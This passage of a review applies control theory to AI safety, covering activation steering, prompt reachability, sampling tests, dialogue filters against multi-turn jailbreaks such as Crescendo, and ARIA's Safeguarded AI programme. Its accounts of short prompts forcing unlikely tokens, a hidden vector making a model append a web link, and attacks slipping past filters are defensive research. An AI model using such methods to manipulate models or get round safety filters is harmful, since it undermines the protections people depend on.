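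Measuring the activation seems to account for much of the improvement. Setpoint-PID doesn't use the Jacobians, but it beat the offline PID version on five of the six models where both ran, although the text was damaged on one of those five, Llama-3.2-1B. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it performed about as well as Activation-LQR. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more than Activation-LQR did at low λ. At high λ, its text became incoherent, while Activation-LQR's mostly stayed readable. This fits the theory, since the regulator penalizes large pushes. A comparison with a plain proportional controller that measured the same error and pushed straight along v would have shown more directly what the Jacobians add.

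The truthfulness test used questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers a judge model rates as true, multiplied by the share it rates as informative. Activation-LQR raised the score from 46.2% to 63.6% on Llama-3-8B, from 53.2% to 76.3% on Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55.3% to 84.7% on Qwen-2.5-32B. Setpoint-PID scored 63.0%, 61.5% and 78.5% on the same three models.

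Steering also lowered the two Qwen models' MMLU scores by about seven points each, even though it made them more truthful on TruthfulQA. The vector may partly encode a manner of answering, such as denying popular beliefs, that suits TruthfulQA's questions. Skifstad and colleagues also built the vectors from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version they tested on, and they don't report holding any out. Each vector is an average over many questions, so it can't store much about any one of them, but new questions would have been a fairer test.

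The toxicity vectors transferred to comments from a different collection, where Activation-LQR cut Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 7.18% to 0.24%. Activation-LQR can also steer towards harmless topics. When it steered stories beginning "Once upon a time" towards football and churches at once, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share about football from 14% to 90% and the share about churches from 2% to 62%.

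On Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR reduces speed from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and its K(k) matrices take up 2 gigabytes on top of the model's 9.6. Activation Addition has no measurable effect on speed. Most of Activation-LQR's overhead looks avoidable, because neither K(k) nor v(k) changes while the model runs. A developer could store their product, one vector per layer, instead of a matrix with about 17 million entries. In this form, Activation-LQR is a steering vector that takes later layers into account and changes its size according to a measurement.

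### What the guarantee covers

Cheng and Amo Alonso's guarantee and Skifstad and colleagues' bound on feature strength both concern a projection, which is an activation's position along one chosen direction. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so fixing one projection leaves 4,095 independent directions free. In the two-number example, (3.2, 2.4) and (0, 0) are different activations with the same feature strength. Later layers can also turn a corrected activation into harmful text, as they can with BarrierSteer. Keeping the projection on target therefore doesn't guarantee harmless text, let alone that the model is honest or has good aims.

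A useful controller doesn't need such a guarantee, but without one it should beat simpler ways of getting the same behaviour. Nguyen et al. and Skifstad et al. compare their methods only with other ways of changing activations, not with prompting for polite or truthful answers or fine-tuning on the same examples. Both teams argue that fine-tuning is expensive and can damage unrelated abilities, but a seven-point loss on MMLU is also that kind of damage.

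Skifstad and colleagues' results are also an outside test of PID steering, though the team has a competing method. Nguyen and colleagues found that the PID terms improved on Mean-AcT for both of their language models. In Skifstad and colleagues' re-run, PID steering left more toxicity than Mean-AcT on four of six models, including Gemma-2-2B, but on two of those four Mean-AcT also badly damaged the text. On Qwen-2.5-14B, neither method reduced toxicity. The re-run's truthfulness table gives identical scores and margins of error for PID steering on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

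## Controllability tests and fitted models of language-model behaviour

Steering methods rely on the assumption that some intervention can bring a model's output to the target, which control engineers check separately. The *reachable set* contains every output that the available inputs can produce from a given starting point. A system is *controllable* if, from any starting point, the reachable set contains every desired output.

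Suppose one throttle signal drives two identical cars. A driver can bring both to 25 metres per second, but can't hold one at 25 and the other at 30, because the throttle cancels out of the equation for the difference between their speeds. In a linear system, a short matrix calculation finds every state that the input can't reach, but no such calculation exists for a language model.

Controllability has both benefits and risks for safety. Developers want an accurate, polite answer to be reachable from any conversation, but if every output is reachable, harmful outputs are too. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) uses the term more loosely, to mean people's ability to stop or override a deployed agent.

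### Two attempts from 2023

In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. They define the state as the window of most recent tokens that the model can read. Random sampling gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so every state is trivially reachable. They therefore call a model controllable only if a suitable prompt produces the desired sentence almost certainly.

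They also narrow the targets to "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that somebody could assemble from pieces of text on the internet, because nearly all token sequences are gibberish. Two sentences count as having the same meaning if a trained scoring function puts them in the same class.

Their theorems describe a conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding a token. To control the last few tokens, a user must be able to make the model produce any token next by changing only the earlier part of the window. This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. They prove that a much stronger condition is sufficient. With the rest of the window fixed, each possible choice of one token must make the model produce a different next token, so that the choices together cover the whole vocabulary.

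A real model probably doesn't meet this condition for individual tokens. Soatto and colleagues instead postulate a similar condition for meanings, that a well-trained model effectively matches each input meaning with exactly one output meaning. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that experiments large enough to test it are not yet feasible. The experiments they did run test whether language models can judge complete answers, as reward models do. These support their definition of meaning but don't test controllability.

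*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) objects that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes such results hard to use in practice. An attacker, for example, can type gibberish. The paper allows any tokens and proves a limit on what a prompt can do to a single attention layer.

Suppose that the text in the window is fixed and somebody adds k tokens to it. For each fixed token, the layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which splits into a part from the fixed text and a part from the added tokens. To hit a target vector, the added part must cancel everything in the fixed part that is at right angles to the target. Let r be the length of that perpendicular component before anyone adds tokens. The target is out of reach if

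r > k·s·exp(a)/g,

where s is an upper limit on the length of an added token's value vector, a is an upper limit on its attention score, and g is the sum of exp(score) over the fixed text. Adding tokens also dilutes the fixed part, but both parts have the same denominator, so it drops out of the comparison.

If r = 0.5, s = 1, g = 100 and a = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.027 per added token, so no prompt of 18 tokens or fewer can reach the target. If a = 10, a single token contributes about 220 and the theorem rules out nothing. The bound is informative only for layers where attention scores stay low. It also applies only to a single layer with a vector as its target, whereas a full model has dozens of layers, adds each layer's result to the existing vector, and outputs a word. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the bound to complete transformer blocks as an open problem.

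Their experiments tested whole models. In each trial, they took a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tested whether placing some prompt of at most ten tokens before it would make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the token that actually followed the passage was reachable in over 97% of 5,000 trials. The 75 tokens that each model ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. When the targets were drawn from Falcon-7b's whole ranking, 46% were reachable.

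These figures are lower limits, because a search that finds no prompt doesn't prove that none exists. Among the tokens that the search could reach, a token's original ranking had little to do with the prompt length needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer. An output's low probability in ordinary use is poor evidence that no prompt can produce it. These results are for single tokens, whereas a harmful answer may take hundreds, and Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work.

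### GenCtrl and its two bounds

*GenCtrl* treats the model as a black box and samples conversations, so it needs no assumptions about attention or meaning. It divides the range of possible outputs into N bins, for example ten levels of formality. A bin counts as reachable from a starting prompt if at least a fraction p of randomly drawn user inputs lead to it.

A bin that meets this threshold escapes m independent samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of the N bins is therefore at most N·(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, a tester needs

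m ≥ log(δ/N)/log(1 − p),

and at least N samples in any case. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 180 conversations from each starting prompt.

Controllability also requires the same bins to be reachable from other starting prompts. *GenCtrl* settles for a share of at least 1 − α of them, since nobody can try them all. It repeats the sampling for k starting prompts and keeps only the bins that turn up every time. If α = 0.1, a bin that is reachable from fewer than 90% of starting prompts should survive with a probability below 0.9ᵏ. By a standard inequality, the weight of wrongly kept bins stays below ε, except with probability δ′, if

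k ≥ log(ε·δ′)/log(1 − α).

With both tolerances at 0.05, the tester needs 57 starting prompts. All 57 reachable sets must also be correct, so the joint confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 0.90. The test takes 57 × 180 = 10,260 conversations, which require little compute for a small model.

The proof of the bound on k has a gap because it assumes that each estimated reachable set contains only bins above the 5% threshold, but 180 samples will nearly always hit a bin with a 4% chance too. If a bin has a 6% chance from half of the starting prompts and a 4% chance from the other half, it will probably remain after all 57 rounds, although only half of the prompts reach it by the 5% threshold. Such errors make a model look more controllable than it is under the definition, so they don't weaken a finding that a model is *not* controllable.

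The bound on the sample size m held in a test on Gemma3-4B with one starting prompt. The researchers used 10,000 scored replies to approximate the true distribution and ran the procedure 200 times. For a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 104 samples, but about 40 were enough.

### Asking for a level of formality

The main experiment is a feedback loop with a simulated user as the controller. The user asks for a story with a given formality between 0 and 100%, and a classifier scores the reply. The user then gives the requested and actual scores, says whether the reply was too formal or too informal, and asks for another attempt.

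None of the three models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, was fully controllable within five turns when the request contained no examples, and all three leaned towards formal text. When the request included five example sentences with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

The feedback often caused overshoot and sometimes achieved nothing. When asked for 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then corrected it to 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, it gave four replies, all scoring between 99.6% and 99.8%. After the first reply, it only swapped words, replacing "at once" with "immediately" and then with "without delay".

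Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable range kept growing with model size, but accuracy improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing formality at random would give an average error of 0.33, and always writing at 0.5 would give 0.25. This is therefore a weak result, although the model's formality did rise and fall with the request.

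Results on one task poorly predicted results on another. When requests for a particular average word length included examples, Gemma3-4B could cover 61% of the range, compared with 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which tended to repeat stock sentences about foxes and cats. Yet Qwen3-4B was perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request. SmolLM3-3B was usually right too, but it failed the controllability test, since a model can have high average accuracy even if control fails from some starting prompts.

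Conversely, a model can be controllable without responding well to obvious requests. Two image generators produced every level of colour saturation in the test, so they were controllable by definition, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. A good controller requires a controllable model, but it must also find the input that produces each level.

### Why sampling scales and what it misses

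The two formulas depend on the number of bins and the tolerances, but not on the number of weights or the size of the state, so the same 180 conversations suffice for a model with a billion weights or a trillion. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about the same sample in a small country as in a large one. A sampling guarantee is much easier to establish than a result from a verifier such as α,β-CROWN because it covers only how often things happen under one distribution of inputs. The verifier has to account for every input in a set, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

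A sample of 180 can miss rare outputs. If one conversation in 10,000 ends in a harmful reply, the sample has less than a 2% chance of including one. Lowering p to 0.0001 while keeping δ at 0.001 would take about 76,000 conversations per starting prompt with just two bins, safe and unsafe. For 57 prompts, that is more than four million conversations.

*GenCtrl* understates the number of samples needed in its worked example, which tests whether prompting can produce every toxicity score from 0 to 0.4, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and a 5% failure chance. It gives 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With only 2,204 samples, the formula's upper bound on the chance of missing a reachable bin is 88% instead of the intended 5%.

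A change in the inputs is harder to deal with because more samples don't help. In the formality test, every opening request came from one template with a number filled in. *GenCtrl* states that its guarantees don't carry over to other inputs, starting prompts or scoring methods, and an attacker will choose other inputs. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 18 quintillion four-token prompts. If only a handful of them make a normally unlikely token the most likely next one, random sampling will practically never find one, although Bhargava and colleagues' search did find such prompts. Sampling is therefore suited to testing whether ordinary users can get what they ask for, but it provides little evidence about what a determined attacker can get.

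### Fitting a model to recorded behaviour

Controllability tests don't predict what a model will do next. For that, engineers use system identification.

As in reward learning, the data must vary enough to distinguish the candidates. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a car's drag coefficient c and the pull of the slope d from a drive at a steady 25 metres per second with a driving force of 500 newtons. The records fit c = 20 and d = 0, but they fit c = 10 and d = 250 just as well. At 30 metres per second, the first pair predicts a force of 600 newtons and the second 550, so data at that speed would distinguish them. The engineer can't estimate the car's mass from these records, because mass affects the driving force only when the speed changes.

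The choice of candidate models also matters, since a drag term proportional to speed will fit badly if real drag grows with the square of speed. The final step is validation, which means checking the fitted model's predictions on data not used in the fit.

*ASPIRE* (2026) hands these decisions to a language-model agent, which selects the method and fits the equations. The final error is measured on test data that the agent can't see. All 30 test runs produced valid models, at a cost of $0.96 to $3.38 per run. The most common fault was an inaccurate or unsupported claim about how the agent had chosen the model's structure. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) trains one network on many synthetic systems so that it can predict a new system's output from a sample of that system's record. Neither paper applies system identification to AI, which is what alignment researchers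 would like to do.

Language models are an unusual case for system identification because their developers already have the exact dynamics, in the form of the weights, but lack a model small enough to analyse. An outsider who can only send messages and read replies is closer to the usual position of an engineer, who has to infer a system's dynamics from its inputs and outputs.

### Reading the state from the text

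A system is *observable* if an observer can work out its state from its recorded outputs. If the only reading from the two cars is their average speed, an observer can't tell speeds of 25 and 25 from speeds of 20 and 30, however long the recording runs.

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, applied the idea of observability to transformers. The paper uses "feelings", partly as a joke, to mean internal trajectories that the text doesn't reveal. For an ordinary transformer that picks tokens deterministically, observability is almost trivial. The state is a window of the last c tokens, so after the model has output c tokens, an observer has seen the whole state. If the opening prompt is visible too, the state is known from the start. Anyone with the weights can then recompute every activation.

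A hidden system prompt changes this, and most commercial chatbots have one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different hidden prompts, each a single token, and compared the replies to the same user message. Even after 100 tokens of text, the largest group of prompts that produced identical replies contained about 35% of the prompts on GPT-2 and 20% on LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was a vector that didn't match any token, the figures were 70% and 15%.

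Two outputs from a language model can be identical up to some point and then diverge. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden vector for LLaMA-2-7B that produced this effect. With the vector, the model's answer to a question about the dangers of language models matched its ordinary answer word for word until a final sentence, which sent the reader to a web link. They also proved that models that pass vectors instead of tokens from step to step can be unobservable. This matters for any model designed to reason in its activations without writing the reasoning down.

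A better question can reveal more about a model's hidden prompt. Liu and colleagues optimised a user message to draw different replies from different hidden prompts. On GPT-2, this message reduced the largest group of hidden prompts with identical replies to 1% of the 1,000 tested. The idea is useful for auditors, though the prompts within that group were still indistinguishable.

Observability is also a weak property. Researchers could know every activation in a fully observable model without knowing what the activations represent, and the model could still behave in ways nobody expected.

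### A fitted model of dialogue

Attackers often spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) fitted a model of how such conversations develop and used it to block dangerous messages before they reach the language model.

An existing network first turns each user message and each reply into a vector, u(k) for the message and z(k) for the reply at turn k. Two small networks, f and g, then form the fitted dynamics:

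x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k)) and z(k) = g(x(k), u(k)),

with x(0) = 0. The hidden state x summarises the conversation. Training chooses f and g to minimise the squared error in the predicted reply vectors over recorded conversations.

Another network, h, takes the state and the next message as input and outputs the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus that of the most likely safe rating. Its training labels come from a language model that rates replies. Negative values indicate safety, the reverse of the usual convention for barrier functions. The filter blocks a message if h is too high.

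Hu and colleagues tested the filter on closed models, which required only the text. The first three columns of results show how often each attack succeeded, first without the filter and then with it.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Conversation quality (out of 10) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 37.5% | 8.00 → 7.59 | 7.8% → 7.8% |
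| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 9.35 → 8.77 | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% | 9.22 → 8.83 | 3.9% → 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% | 9.14 → 8.61 | 5.2% → 7.4% |

The filter helped in every case but slightly reduced quality. It was less effective against Crescendo, which adapts its questions to the model's replies. About a quarter of those attacks still succeeded on three of the four models. These models are now old, but the filter works from text alone, so it can be used with newer ones.

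By the theorem behind the filter, a conversation stays safe if h is low enough for every message the user might plausibly send now, and would still be low enough for every message after that. Nobody can list those messages, so Hu and colleagues assume that the recorded attack messages are the worst available at each turn, which reduces the condition to a check on the messages in the data. A cleverer attacker would break the assumption. As with other text filters, the guarantee covers only a network's prediction of harm, which can differ from the actual harm.

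The margins can also be tiny. In one conversation about heist films, the filter passed a question about how characters plan their heists (h = −0.0010) and blocked a request for an actual plan (h = +0.0002). Both decisions were right, but a very small error in h would have reversed either one.

This method is only partly system identification. The state depends only on the user's messages, so f followed by h is a recurrent classifier that reads those messages one at a time. The training on predicted replies and an extra penalty meant to keep the next turn safe come from control theory. The results in the table are for the whole filter, so they don't show how accurately f and g predict replies or how much the training and the penalty each add.

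An engineer would probably update the state with each of the language model's replies, as a Kalman filter corrects its state estimate whenever a new measurement arrives. The fitted model leaves these replies out of the state because it assumes that the same messages always lead to much the same replies. If the language model happens to reveal something dangerous at turn 3, the fitted state at turn 4 is the same as if it had refused.

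### Fitted dynamics and interpretability

In 2026, Wilson and Akrout fitted simpler dynamics to individual replies. They treated the token vectors of a reply as a trajectory, and fitted one model to factual replies and another to hallucinated ones, which are fluent but false. Their models are linear after a change of variables known as a Koopman representation. For example, the system x → 0.9x, y → 0.5y + x² is nonlinear, but if we track s = x² as a third variable, then s → 0.81s and y → 0.5y + s, and all three equations are linear. Real systems may need many extra variables, so researchers usually use an approximation.

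With both models fitted, one can classify a new reply by comparing it with each. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) analyses how the error of such a test depends on the difference between the two sets of dynamics. Engineers use similar tests to detect faults in machinery. The approach depends on false replies following different paths from true ones, and it isn't obvious that they always do. A reply with the wrong year may follow almost the same path as one with the right year.

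*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts measures that neuroscientists use to distinguish waking from unconscious brains and applies them to the activations of GPT-2-medium. It reports that structured reasoning scores higher than repetitive or noisy text. The score can separate kinds of activity, but it doesn't predict the next activation, so a controller couldn't use it as a model of the dynamics.

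Interpretability researchers also study what happens inside a model, but mostly with other tools. They train probes to read a property from an activation, break activations down into recognisable features, and trace which components produce a particular answer. *Dynamical Systems Analysis* criticises such methods for rarely addressing how activations evolve over time.

An interpretability researcher who replaces one activation and records how the answer changes is applying a test input, as an engineer does by opening a throttle. But the engineer wants a compact model that predicts future outputs with a known error, even if its variables have no clear meaning. The interpretability researcher wants to explain the computation, and may be satisfied with an account of one small part of it. *GenCtrl* lacks such an account because it doesn't examine the model's internals, so it can establish that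 SmolLM3-3B fails to control formality but not why.

The average Jacobians in Activation-LQR are probably the closest thing so far to an identified model of activations that a working controller uses. But they don't describe how one token's activations affect the next token's, and most problems in a long conversation would develop through those effects.

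## Programmes to build AI safety on control engineering

The filters and controllers described so far each use one tool from control theory. An engineer certifying an autopilot combines several: a model of the aircraft, a written requirement, a proof that the controller meets the requirement under that model, and a simpler controller to fall back on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same combination for AI in general.

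### A model, a specification and a proof

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't. A tool such as α,β-CROWN bounds a network's outputs, whereas this proof also has to cover their effects on the world.

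Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. A trained black-box simulator is a Level 1 world model, as would be the learned world models in robot safety filters. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests at Level 1 to proofs short enough for people to read at Level 10. Strong guarantees require a verifier of at least Level 8, where a tester knows how much of the state space is still unchecked.

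An untrusted AI system can do the hardest part, finding the proof. A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to trust only the checker, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

The guarantee still depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a controller acts once an hour and ε is 0.001. The guaranteed probability is then 97.6% for a day but only 0.016% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in 870,000, and it would be hard to collect enough data to establish this.

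### A battery with a backup plan

Power grids are one of the more plausible settings for this approach, because engineers know the physics, measure the system continuously and already have controllers to compare with. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists real-time matching of supply and demand as a possible demonstration. It also describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, a way to use an unverified learned controller. A monitor checks each action in advance and allows it only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards.

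Suppose an island has wind turbines, a battery that holds 50 megawatt-hours (MWh), and a gas generator that takes an hour to start. Engineers have established that demand exceeds the wind supply by at most 20 megawatts. The backup controller stops all sales of stored energy and starts the generator, so it needs 20 MWh in the battery to cover the wait. Every hour, a learned controller proposes a sale of stored energy to the mainland, and a monitor checks whether it would leave enough for the backup. If the proposed sale is 25 MWh, the battery could be down to 50 − 25 − 20 = 5 MWh an hour later, so the monitor rejects the sale and the backup takes over. A sale of 10 MWh would leave at least 20 MWh, so the monitor allows it.

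The proof is by induction, like the one for barrier functions. At the start, the backup can keep the system running, and every permitted action preserves that ability. When the monitor can't approve an action, the backup takes over from a state in which it is sure to work. The learned controller can be any size because the proof doesn't depend on its internals.

The monitor does the same job as a least-restrictive filter but doesn't need a safety value function. It only has to predict what one known controller would do, rather than find the best action in every state. But a poor backup makes the system overcautious. If the generator started in half an hour, the backup would need only 10 MWh, and the learned controller could sell 20 MWh.

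All of this depends on the 20-megawatt limit. If a storm shuts down the wind turbines and the shortfall reaches 30 megawatts, a 20 MWh reserve lasts 40 minutes and the island loses power before the generator is ready. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and then switching to the backup, but this backup relies on the same wrong limit. They therefore suggest basing the backup on weaker assumptions. A limit of 30 megawatts would have protected the island but required a larger reserve.

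The method also needs a safe state that the system can return to. Power grids and cars have one, but it is hard to say what the safe state would be for an assistant that has already given thousands of people bad medical advice.

### Does the proof only move the difficulty?

Critics object that most of the difficulty is in building the world model and writing the specification, so a verifier would solve the easier part of the problem. The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough.

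Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that specifying a world model at least puts them in writing, so that regulators can dispute them. The second reply is a good one, though the written assumptions may still be false.

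Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a system's knowledge could be spread over billions of weights in a form nobody can audit. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose listing a set of possible behaviours and making the proof cover all of them. This works well for a grid, where engineers can allow for any demand between two limits. A chatbot's set would have to include readers who misunderstand or misuse an answer, and few useful answers are safe for all of them.

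A capable system also influences which situations arise, so ε has to be small in those situations, not just in the ones engineers tested. If the world model wrongly treats some high-reward action as harmless, a system that searches for the permitted action with the highest reward will tend to find it. Text filters that search for outputs a classifier accepts have the same weakness.

Specifications can go wrong in less obvious ways. An example in Dalrymple's thesis allows the AI system at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. But if a power grid's controller did nothing, the whole city might lose power. Everyone would then count as harmed in the comparison, so a controller that blacked out the city would meet the specification. Comparing the AI system with the existing controller would fix this case, but somebody has to notice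 the problem first.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification has to be very accurate if a powerful system optimises against it, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, and that AI systems can help people write and criticise specifications. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what a self-driving car's cameras should recognise as a pedestrian, but a rule against collisions only has to refer to positions. Some useful tasks need very little specification, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These replies work well for machines with a definite job but help much less with a general assistant, because they don't provide a formal definition of harmful advice.

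### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million behind the idea. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. His original thesis, from early 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper" built from the most capable general models. These would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train a narrower controller that people would deploy only after a successful proof. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common claim:

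| Technical area | Work | Claim to refute |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | A language and software for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
| TA2, Machine learning | AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | Provably safe systems would not be competitive |
| TA3, Applications | Use in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Nobody would use such systems |

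Dalrymple also hoped that success would persuade rival developers and states to use advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees until society could defend itself against rogue AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, an agreement to do so could hold if the process took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way.

In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single UK non-profit that would do all the TA2 work from the beginning of 2026. Bidders had to raise at least £3.6 million more from other funders. Applications closed on 1 October. On 28 November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the agency had stopped the selection. The last four or five leading models had each been more capable than he expected,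 and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. He now expected general models to gain many of the abilities that TA2 was meant to develop, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. After he told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, the chief technology officer asked whether they could stop immediately, and he quickly agreed.

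ARIA cancelled TA2 before anyone received the main award, so the programme never tested the claim that provably safe systems would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple's explanation is believable for proof search and model writing. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes several companies that now use AI to verify software and hardware or plan to, including one involving Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. But TA2 was also supposed to train a controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers on a complex system. Better general models don't show that this is possible, and the neural controllers in the 2026 verification event had at most 12 inputs.

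ARIA later dropped the main phase of TA3 as well, in which two to four teams would have built products for physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from June 2026, the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events later disproved this. ARIA allowed existing projects to finish. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and began working with industrial partners on tools to deliver more drugs on time.

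Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling and gives two reasons. The first is the speed of AI progress, and the second is that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. General models may have overtaken TA2's technical work, but they did nothing to achieve Dalrymple's political aim, which the programme has set aside.

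The new plan is to build open-source software that large groups of AI agents can use to write programs and prove them correct. Control theory remains relevant. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find, and a main controller with a monitor and a backup is still a possible later application. She also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The critics made a similar point, and one part of the programme now studies how people can audit those assumptions.

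The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control rely on. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with a crew. ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly. Cybersecurity also largely avoids the world-model problem, since a firewall's behaviour depends mainly on its code and hardware, which engineers can describe exactly. ARIA has put off the difficult cases that critics had in mind, where the model includes people and physical surroundings.

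*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million fund for this work, in which projects run in eight-week sprints and an independent team attacks the software after each sprint. Each team of builders could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. On 3 December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still invited applications and did not yet list the teams from the first round, which closed in July. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

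### Perrier's control stack

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, asks alignment researchers to adopt formal control theory directly. He complains that many alignment results are observations about particular models and are hard to generalise or compare, and that researchers rarely study how safeguards at different levels affect one another. His "Alignment Control Stack" has ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to society. Each layer has its own state, measurements and inputs, and should give the layer above it a guarantee, such as a bound on its gain or its reachable set.

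Perrier illustrates this with a small model that joins training to behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t) and y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t).

Here w is the list of weights, u the update, y a safety score, c a known vector, and ξ and v random noise. A linear quadratic regulator computes the updates, and a Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score. With one weight and equal penalties on errors and updates, the Riccati recursion gives an update that removes about 62% of the weight's deviation from its target at each step.

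The example has problems beyond its simplicity. The regulator needs the target weights, but developers who knew them could load them into the model and skip training. The filter receives only the score, which gives information about the weights in the single direction c. The weights can't be worked out from that score alone, just as two cars' speeds can't be worked out from their average. If noise moves the weights in other directions too, uncertainty about them grows without limit, and the steady-state filter that Perrier uses doesn't exist. Developers can read the weights directly, so they could do without the filter, but they would still need a safety score that depends linearly on the weights.

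Perrier anticipates the objection that large models are too complex for control theory. He replies that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems, and that approximate methods such as model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and then replans, already run in real time. He also suggests worst-case optimisation as a defence against models that exploit badly written objectives. This would require defining the set of possible errors in the objective, and researchers who tried worst-case training on language models had no good way to define such a set. Perrier runs no experiments, so his paper is best read as a research proposal. The stack could still be useful as a checklist, because decisions made much earlier about a model's training data can cause a filter on the model's outputs to fail.

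### Funders and authors

Control theory is not on the list of subjects that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose for its main alignment fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
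- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation
- AI control

The last of these means safeguards, not control theory, as the introduction to The Alignment Project makes clear. The nearest area to control theory is probably the one on guarantees in reinforcement learning. But UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* is mainly about deception, deliberate underperformance and the exploitation of rewards. It calls for experiments on stability, meaning whether small changes in inputs can drastically change the results of oversight methods, but it doesn't mention control theory.

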